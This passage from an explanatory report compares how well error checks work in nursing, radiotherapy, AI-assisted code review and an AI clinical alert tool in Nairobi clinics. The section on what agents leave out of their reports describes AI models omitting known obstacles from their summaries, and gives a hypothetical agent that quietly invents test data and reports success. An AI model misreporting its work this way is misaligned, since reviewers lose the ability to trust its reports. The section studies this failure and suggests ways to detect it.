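| Busy | 1,000 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Together | 2,000 | 110 of 500 (22%) | 390 of 1,500 (26%) |

The checked doses had fewer errors (odds ratio about 0.80) only because nurses did most of their checks in calm conditions. The researchers used regression to adjust for the differences they had recorded, but it can't correct for unrecorded ones, such as how rushed a nurse felt.

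The comparison could also be biased against checking. Nurses chose to check injections and other non-oral drugs more often than tablets and syrups, and if those doses are harder to prepare, the comparison would underestimate the benefit. Or the benefit may be real, because a nurse who asks for help when she is unsure gives her colleague a reason to look carefully. Only a trial that assigned checks at random could distinguish between these explanations.

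The cost is easier to establish. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

### Why the second check is rarely independent

A medication record shows that two nurses signed, but not how they checked. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) reports what researchers saw during 230 hours on three children's wards in the north of England. The rules required independent second checks for most medicines, but the researchers saw very few. In the typical check, which they call "performative at best", one nurse showed the other the bottle, named the drug and the volume she wanted, and got a yes or no.

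The nurses' reasons were that they were short of time and colleagues, and often gave the same drug to the same child for days. One asked why she should repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Like the captain with altitudes, she is nearly always right, but the habit will fail her when someone has changed the prescription.

Technology meant to enforce the check did not fit the work either. One hospital had barcode scanners that compared the drug and the patient's wristband with the prescription. But the laptops had to go from room to room on trolleys, staff borrowed them for other jobs, and spilt syrup made labels unreadable. Nurses overrode the system and signed by hand. Sutherland and colleagues argue that interviews alone would not have revealed such workarounds, because people in interviews describe only what they are willing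 to disclose.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies from several countries and found much the same obstacles. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medicine rooms hindered checks, and often no second nurse was available. Nurses were also less likely to seek a check if they knew the drug well or thought the risk was low. Like the first officers who let captains' deviations pass, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones.

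Nurses checked some steps less consistently than others. In one British children's hospital in the review, they double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation less than a third of the time. An independent check should be best at catching miscalculations. But the calculation also takes the most effort to repeat, and a nurse who has heard the answer can easily skip it. In another study, graduate nurses had a colleague check 97% of the relevant drugs during preparation but only 80% at the bedside, because the colleague was already in the medicine room and would have had to walk to the patient.

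Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main causes are in how hospitals organise the work. They advise hospitals to require independent checks for higher-risk drugs and provide the staff to do them. Reminders, training and barcode audits increased compliance in the four studies that tried them. Higher compliance is weak evidence of safer care, because the Australian nurses complied almost perfectly and still hardly ever checked independently.

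### What a survey of errors cannot settle

Observing nurses is expensive, so researchers often ask hospitals how many errors they have. *Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 117 Italian newborn units, of which 89 replied. Of the 35 units that double-checked the preparation of high-risk drugs only, 24 reported five or more errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 that double-checked every drug. The odds ratio is 6.0, which seems to strongly support checking every drug.

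But the survey counted reports, and

reported errors = errors made × share noticed × share reported.

A safer unit can look worse in error reports because it notices a larger share of its errors. A unit that makes 100 errors, notices 10% of them and reports half of those will report 5, while a unit that makes 40 errors, notices half of them and reports half of those will report 10.

Several of the survey's results suggest that reporting explains much of the difference in error counts between units. Units with an electronic reporting system had almost five times the odds of being in the high-error group, and those that allowed anonymous reports had three times the odds. An anonymous form is unlikely to cause medication errors. Units in the north had 14.5 times the odds of those in the south and islands. Of the 24 units that did no double-checks during preparation, 9 reported five or more errors,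 a much lower share than among the units that checked high-risk drugs. If these counts were accurate, they would imply that checking some drugs is more dangerous than checking none.

Massenzi and colleagues acknowledge that better surveillance probably explains the results for electronic and anonymous reporting. They interpret the same figures on double-checks both as a sign that selective checks detect more errors and as support for checking everything. The survey can't show which interpretation is right. About 80% of the units had no annual error report, so many answers were estimates, and they concerned 2020 although the survey ran in 2022 and 2023.

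### What radiotherapy checks could have caught

Radiotherapy clinics use many checks in series and keep records of near misses, so researchers can ask which check would have stopped each one. Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2011) did this for 250 near misses at two academic centres in *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures at Preventing Errors*. X-ray images taken on the treatment machine to confirm the patient's position could have detected 53% of them. Many clinics also measure the beams without the patient before intensity-modulated treatment, but this test could have detected almost none. It compares the machine's output with the plan, so a wrong plan can pass if the machine delivers it accurately.

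The group's fuller paper of 2012, *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, covers 4,407 incidents from 2007 to 2010. The group took the 292 that could have been most serious, plus 30 milder ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each. The physicist's review of the plan before treatment had the highest detection rate, at 63%, and every other check was below 50%. Seven checks combined reached 97%, and adding more did not help. The best combination included reviews by a physicist and a physician, a pause by the radiographers before treatment, and measurement of the radiation that passes through the patient.

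Later papers sometimes misquote the figure for the physicist's review. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist method* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) gives it as 67%, but the figure in the original abstract is 63%. The rate in Gopan's planted-error experiment, described earlier, was 67%, so someone may have confused the two.

The two results measure different things in any case. The 63% is the share of incidents that a physicist could have detected. Like the observable share, it is an upper limit that doesn't account for tired or hurried reviewers. The 97% is also an upper limit, reached only if all seven checks work perfectly. On average, four of the checks could each have detected a given serious incident. If each of those four caught only half of the incidents it could detect, and they missed incidents independently, about 6% of such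 incidents would get past all four. More would get through if the checkers' misses were dependent in the way described earlier.

Even the upper limits on what these checks can detect are uncertain. The 2011 paper estimates that measuring the radiation behind the patient could have detected 83% of near misses, but the 2012 paper puts the figure below 50%, as it does for every other check except the physicist's review. The choice of incidents, or the judgement of what a check could have detected, must affect the results considerably. Both papers also rely on voluntary reports, which leave out the errors most likely to have been missed by every check.

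### What the physicist's review did catch

In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used incident records and found that the physicist's review had detected 38% of the recorded events that reached it. Gopan and colleagues later measured a detection rate of 67% using planted errors.

Part of the gap is probably real, because errors are more frequent in experiments and people are more alert to them. The mix of errors also differed.

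The rest may come from how people report errors. A physicist who spots a wrong value can send the plan back and keep working, whereas an error found at the treatment machine delays a patient and is more likely to be logged. The table shows two invented clinics with very different reviews and the same record.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach the review | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the review catches | 60 | 30 |
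| Of these, errors that staff log | 20 | 30 |
| Errors that staff catch later and log | 32 | 49 |
| Review's share of logged errors | 38% | 38% |

Clinic A's records understate how well the review performs because staff log only a third of its catches, while clinic B's overstate it because 21 errors never reached the log. The true detection rate for ordinary plan review may well lie between 38% and 67%, but undiscovered errors could make it lower.

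Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, propose a way to estimate how many errors nobody found. It works when a clinic makes the same check twice, as many do when a physicist reviews a plan before treatment and again in the first week. Suppose each check catches the same share c of the errors that reach it. The first finds c × N of the N errors, and the second finds c × (1 − c) × N. If the two checks find N₁ and N₂ errors, then

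c = 1 − N₂ / N₁

N = N₁² / (N₁ − N₂).

At their own clinic, the first check found 8 dose calculation errors in 2,358 chart checks, and the second found 2 more. This gives a catch rate of 75% for each check and a total of about 11 errors, so roughly one got past both.

The method needs only a good log of both checks, but it assumes that each check catches the same share of the errors that reach it. Under the high dependence in the nuclear handbook, the same counts of 8 and 2 would mean that the first check caught 8 of 16 errors and that 6 escaped both checks. Kim and colleagues mention a clinic where the second review found no errors. Their formula implies that the first review caught every error, but the record would look the same if the second reviewers had approved whatever they saw.

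### An error rate that doubled when the checker looked for more

A computer program can check every treatment plan against the same list and log everything it finds. *Development and evaluation of an automated report-based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that compares more than 50 items in the planning software with the clinic's treatment records in about ten seconds. Over a year, Semeniuk and Wroe ran it on 463 plans before a physicist reviewed them.

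At first, the program found an error in about 25% of the charts. In October 2024, Semeniuk and Wroe extended it to check whether staff had scheduled the type of imaging that the physician had prescribed for positioning the patient. The share of charts with a detected error rose to about 55%. Without the imaging errors, it would have risen by only about five percentage points. Staff had presumably been making these errors all along, but the program had not checked for them.

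Any measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. Xia's team, at the Cleveland Clinic, reported errors in only 1% to 4% of plans each year. They counted errors that radiographers found and reported in their first check of the chart, while Semeniuk and Wroe counted every mismatch that a program could detect. These figures therefore can't show which clinic is safer.

Most of the errors in the 2026 study were minor. In the most common imaging error, staff scheduled two kinds of image when the physician had prescribed only one. But the program also found timers that would have cut off the beam before it delivered the full dose, and five plans needed replanning because of errors such as a misplaced isocentre.

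Semeniuk and Wroe also ran the program on 159 plans that physicists had already reviewed by hand and approved, and found errors in 37% of them, compared with 49% of the plans awaiting review over the whole year. The rate for approved plans is about a quarter lower, but this difference does not measure the share of faulty plans the physicists caught. The two batches contained different plans, the first included months before the imaging check began, and the program did not check physicians' written directives in the second. Some physicists may also have noticed a scheduling mismatch and decided it was not worth sending the plan back, much as pilots let small deviations pass.

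The program is more useful for showing where errors come from. One planner had imaging errors in 49% of charts and another in 2%. Two planners misnamed beam sets in about a third of their charts, always in the same way, because they had misunderstood the department's rules. Explaining the rules to them once would prevent more errors than catching each wrong name at review.

Xia and colleagues required planners to run their checking program before producing the plan report. Planners could also run it while they worked, when errors were still easy to correct. Reported planning errors fell from 3.4% of plans before the program to 1.5% afterwards, and more serious errors fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. The rate had already begun to fall the year before, and the clinic was also standardising its documents, so the program may not account for the whole drop. Its checklist grew from 15 items to 27 as staff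 found errors it had missed.

Both programs still need a person. Semeniuk and Wroe leave the physicist to judge the outlines of organs, the alignment of images, and whether the planner used the wrong scan. Every physicist in Gopan's experiment missed the wrong-scan error.

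## Field studies of software written with AI and reviewed by people

Software teams, like radiotherapy clinics, put their work through several checks in a row. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed and describes their purpose. After the checks, someone merges the change into the shared code. Companies keep detailed logs of this process, so researchers can see how checking changes when AI greatly increases the amount of work to check.

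### Five checks and one wrong line

Suppose an online pharmacy and its delivery firm have agreed on free delivery for orders of £50 or more. A manager asks an AI agent to add free delivery "over £50" to the website, and the agent writes a condition that is true only above £50, so a customer who spends exactly £50 pays for delivery. The table shows how this error could get past five checks.

| Check | What it reads | Why it misses the error |
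|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run | The text of the code | "More than 50" and "at least 50" are both valid code |
| Automated tests | The program's output in cases that somebody chose | The tests try orders of £30 and £80 but never £50 |
| AI reviewer | The changed lines, the description and other files in the project | The contract with the delivery firm is not in the project |
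| Human reviewer | Usually the changed lines and the description | The code matches the description, and she has never seen the contract |
| Monitoring after release | Crashes, error messages and response times | The site runs normally while it overcharges people |

A test with an order of exactly £50 would catch the error only if its writer knew the right rule. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may add one that requires a delivery charge on a £50 order, and the faulty code will pass. The error may then go unnoticed until a customer complains.

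### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

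AI probably explains much of the increase, but not all of it. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, allowed for company-wide changes in each month, and estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

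The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the pull requests were longer. The table converts the published percentages into rough counts for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
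| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. People approved nearly all the additional pull requests without comment or left them to AI alone. A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully or at all, just as two nurses' signatures don't show how they checked a dose.

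Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The time for all pull requests recovered sooner because more of them were merged without human comments, and late in the study the company began to let an automated system approve some changes.

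### What reversals capture and what they miss

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and that it didn't rise when individual developers started using AI. One might expect developers to undo more merged changes if less human review had let many more serious faults through.

A reversal is a good sign of a fault that shows quickly and is easy to trace, such as a change that stops customers from logging in. Like hospitals' error reports, a count of reversals leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. It also leaves out faults that developers repair with a new change, and it is a poor measure of how hard working code will be to modify later.

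Suppose that 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and people notice half of the faulty changes and undo half of those. They undo 10 changes, or 1% of the total. Then output doubles and 120 of 2,000 changes are faulty, but people read less of the code and notice only a third of the faulty changes. If they again undo half of those, they undo 20 changes, which is still 1%, although the share of faulty changes has risen from 4% to 6%.

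The study also measured reversals as a share of all pull requests, without tracking whether someone later undid each AI-authored change. Reversals come later than the changes they undo, so rapid growth in new pull requests makes their share look smaller.

At April 2026 levels of AI use, the estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been repairing faulty AI code or clearing a backlog of old bugs, but He and colleagues could not tell which because they had no issue-tracker data. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection, since AI tools write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to identify.

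The researchers looked at what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code after an AI-authored change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were busier in general. The test would miss fixes by colleagues and faults that took more than two weeks to appear, the longest period the researchers examined. The results are fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence against a slow build-up of hidden faults.

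### Is review the bottleneck?

AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

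Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI is a poor replacement for the human part of the work. A standard formula shows what this implies. If AI effort A and human effort H both start at 1 and matter equally, then

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI effort (A) rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the result is close to the observed 30%.

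The estimate doesn't separate review from other human work, though, such as deciding what to build, fitting the parts together and preparing a release. Other figures from the same study suggest that much of the loss comes before formal review. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that autonomous agents raised the number of lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, a lower figure for releases than MIT Sloan's. The largest drop is between lines written and pull requests, and reviewers normally see a change only once there is a pull request. Some of that drop may be due to the time developers spent reading the agent's code themselves. AI can also use more lines to do the same job, so some of the drop may not be a loss.

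Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. A team that releases every Friday could double the number of changes in each release without releasing more often. Demand may matter too, since Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

The company that He and colleagues studied provides better evidence of congestion in review, because the load on reviewers doubled and the queue for careful review slowed. Output still doubled, since many changes no longer had to wait for a person. Review can become a bottleneck, but neither study shows that it is the main one. A more direct test would be to give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and measure whether those teams released more working software than the others.

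### What developers do with an AI reviewer's comments

By April 2026, AI tools reviewed more of that company's pull requests than people did. Field studies usually judge AI reviews by how developers respond to them. At the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives an estimate of about 40% for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that flags departures from the company's written best practices.

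Acceptance rates can vary even for one tool. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a one-week trial of an AI security reviewer on two production lines. Developers on one line accepted more than 70% of its comments. On the other line, the acceptance rate rose by about 37% but remained low.

A review comment can be marked as resolved while the fault remains, because a developer can close the discussion without changing anything or apply a suggested edit that doesn't solve the problem. In the pharmacy example, an AI reviewer might ask whether an order of exactly £50 should qualify for free delivery. If the developer replies that the request said "over £50" and closes the thread, the comment counts as resolved, but a customer who spends exactly £50 still pays for delivery.

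These rates also don't measure sensitivity. A reviewer that comments on 10 of 100 faults, and gets developers to fix all 10, has a resolution rate of 100% and a sensitivity of 10%. Researchers need a list of faults from another source to count the ones a reviewer missed.

### How many known faults AI reviewers miss

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built such a list from the history of real projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the faults in the main test before merging, while the other half had escaped review and were found and fixed later. The researchers gave AI reviewers each original change, without mentioning that it contained a fault, and checked whether any of their five most important comments identified the fault.

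The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the faults that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. AI reviewers were improving quickly. The average of the two rates rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July, and newer models may well do better.

These figures also give a rough idea of how independent the AI reviewer is of the human one. The AI reviewer missed 28.1% of all the faults and 35.8% of those that people had missed. Under the nuclear handbook's formula, these rates give a dependence weight of about 0.11, between low and moderate, so the AI reviewer looks like a useful second check. The true dependence is probably higher, because the test can't include faults that nobody has found.

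Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the faults, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% is a result of the test's design, because the researchers included equal numbers of faults that people had caught and missed. The 82.1% adds the AI reviewer's catches, which were 64.2% of the faults people missed. The combined figure would differ in a project where people catch more or fewer faults before merging.

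Performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from two large private code collections at one company than on the public projects. Only 23% of the faults in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project or evidence from running the program. The difference in visible faults explained about a fifth of the performance gap.

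The AI reviewers opened the file containing the fault in 95.6% of runs but identified the fault in only 56.2%. They used most of their steps to read and search, and ran code in only 8% of steps. In one task, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it.

The test doesn't measure false alarms. The best reviewer made about six comments on each change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known fault. The other comments may have been useful, trivial or wrong. At Beko, developers complained of faulty and irrelevant comments, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find a larger number of minor problems, but didn't help them find additional serious ones or save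 time.

An AI reviewer can describe a problem and still approve the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code would work but still passed the patch, while 106 reviews raised no concern. This resembles the radiographer who noticed every error in the CT scans and then approved them. A team that acts only on the verdict would miss the warnings in those 163 reviews.

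### What an agent leaves out of its report

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a summary, which a busy reviewer may read instead of the code. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out of their summaries obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as calling the omitted problems "known obstacles", which suggests the models had encountered them and failed to report them.

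OpenAI had already found reporting problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release it cancelled in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done.

Suppose the pharmacy asks an agent to change its delivery rule and test the new rule on a file of 5,000 past orders. The file is missing, so the agent makes up ten orders and tests those. It then reports, "I updated the delivery rule, and all tests passed." Both statements are true, and the agent could have written the same sentence if it had tested all 5,000 orders. The observable share of this error is zero for a reviewer who reads only the summary, however carefully she reads, because the evidence comes from whoever is being checked, as with the pulled-back syringe.

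A reviewer might still treat the agent's silence as evidence that nothing went wrong. How much it is worth depends on how often the agent reports obstacles. If a share b of jobs meet an obstacle and the agent mentions it with probability q, then

chance of an obstacle, given silence = b × (1 − q) / (b × (1 − q) + 1 − b).

If 10% of jobs meet an obstacle and the agent mentions 90% of those obstacles, about 1% of the reports that mention no obstacle have left one out. If the agent mentions only 60%, about 4% have. The reviewer can't estimate how often the agent mentions obstacles from its reports alone, because she never sees the omissions. Automation bias could make matters worse if a long run of reports with no obstacles leads her to stop looking elsewhere.

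The reviewer needs more than the evidence the agent chose to show her. The log of the agent's commands would show the failed attempt to open the file and actions that leave no trace in the code, such as the unintended use of websites described in a later section. Rerunning the test on the real orders would show whether the rule works. The company could also require the agent to fill in a field stating how many orders it tested, and have a program compare the answer with the log. The agent would then have to report ten orders, leave the field blank or give a false number, and the program could flag any of these before the reviewer approved the change.

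## Trials of an AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult reads the patient's record during the visit, while the clinician can still change the plan. The AI code reviewers in the last section read a change after it is written. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but diagnoses and prescribes after three years of training and a year's internship.

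### From a button to a background check

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to have a language model comment on the record. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians often skipped the button when a case looked familiar, which is risky because they may feel just as sure of a wrong diagnosis as of a right one. Some complained that the tool recommended medicines they couldn't get in Kenya, or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

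In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of the visits in which clinicians pressed the button. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the record. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

The reviewers also found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of those (58%). Good advice reduced the risk in only 118 of the 547 visits where the first notes raised a safety concern (22%). When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases again, they found that the model had mostly left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician who then changes nothing appears to have followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice takes effort, so the difference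 in rates may not mean that clinicians prefer bad advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs without anyone asking for it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the design. Whenever the clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

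- **Green** means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that she can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem, and she has to acknowledge a pop-up before she can continue. She may then leave her plan as it is.

In one visit, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. The child's record already included a blood test showing anaemia, which the diagnosis didn't mention. After a red alert flagged the omission, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia. The alert did not flag the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, although the child had tested negative for the most common bacterial cause. In another visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic from a toddler's treatment for diarrhoea, because the stool test already in the record had shown no parasites.

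### When to interrupt

Penda first considered running the check only when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, she had often told the patient what would happen next, so although she could still correct an error, it was uncomfortable to do so. Running the check when she finishes each field gives her the advice as she makes the decision. The advice also has to arrive quickly, so Penda prioritized speed over the deeper reasoning of slower models, and its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

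The new timing caused its own problem. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing, acknowledging it took her out of her current field. The software treated this as the end of her entry and checked the half-finished note, which could set off another red alert. The engineers had to stop acknowledgements from triggering a check. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

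Too many alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which people start to dismiss alerts without reading them. AI Consult's prompt defines each alert colour with a description and examples, rather than a numerical threshold that Penda could adjust. Penda used these examples to make missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. In early testing, the tool also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far more detailed notes than the clinics normally keep, so Penda made the rule more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions another early fault: the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

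Testing also led to the yellow and green signals. When the tool had only red pop-ups, it could not flag moderate problems without interrupting clinicians. Without a green tick, they waited in case an alert was coming.

Red alerts were still very common when the 2025 study began. In about 45% of visits, the first result for at least one part of the visit was red. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even after clinicians explained in the notes that the patient was vomiting everything.

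### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the second version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned it to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.

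A panel of 108 physicians read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are derived from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
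| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the raters often disagreed. When two of them read the same record, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 22% of the way from what chance would produce to perfect agreement. Because the raters didn't know which group a record came from, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

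Longer notes are a more serious problem for the comparison. By the end of the study, the typical clinical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Suppose a clinician gives an injection because the patient can't keep tablets down, but doesn't record the reason. A rater may count the injection as an error. If an alert prompts her to add the reason, the rater no longer sees an error, although the patient gets the same injection. Some of the improvement may have come from fuller notes alone.

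The results from AI graders add to this suspicion. When GPT-4.1 graded the records, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians with the tool had revised their notes in response to one language model, and a closely related model then graded those notes.

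The share of visits that started with a red result fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoid red alerts. But red results for treatment alone also fell, so better note-taking probably doesn't explain the whole change.

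The colours helped predict most kinds of error. Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last result for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. But for the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A clinician who takes a green result as proof that her plan is right would be wrong fairly often, at least by the raters' standard.

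### Ignored alerts and two deaths

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red result. It was 35% to 40% at the start whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so seeing them made little difference. Penda then made the alerts more reliable, appointed a high-performing colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and sent clinicians their own rates and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month (which could be chance) to 13% afterwards. Because the technical fixes and the coaching came close together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

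Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. Seven were about visits with the tool and five were about visits without it, and each group included one death.

The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The silent version had produced several red alerts, which the clinician could not see, calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. Several red alerts had advised the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because this happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the system did not yet record acknowledgements.

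Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. The content of the red alerts before these deaths supports this, because they recommended specific urgent care that fitted the patients' signs. The presence of a red alert is weaker evidence, since about 40% of visits without the tool ended with a red alert.

In two other cases with the tool, clinicians also missed or disregarded alerts that would probably have reduced the harm. In three more, the tool missed the problem, which in one case was a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The tool could not have caught the problem in the remaining case with it or in two cases without it, because nobody had entered the necessary details or the patient had left early. The researchers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm, but there were only 12 reports, and they include only problems that somebody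 noticed.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A trial with better follow-up and more independent funding began four days after the study ended.

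### A trial that followed the patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed data from 9,347 of them. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. However, two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

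The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher-level or emergency facility, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

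Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians, each of whom saw many patients, so the mix of clinics could differ between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the group without it. The Pipeline clinic accounted for 2% and 13%, respectively.

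If failure is more common at some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, this imbalance can reverse the overall result. In these invented figures, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with more failures | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with fewer failures | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
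| Together | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

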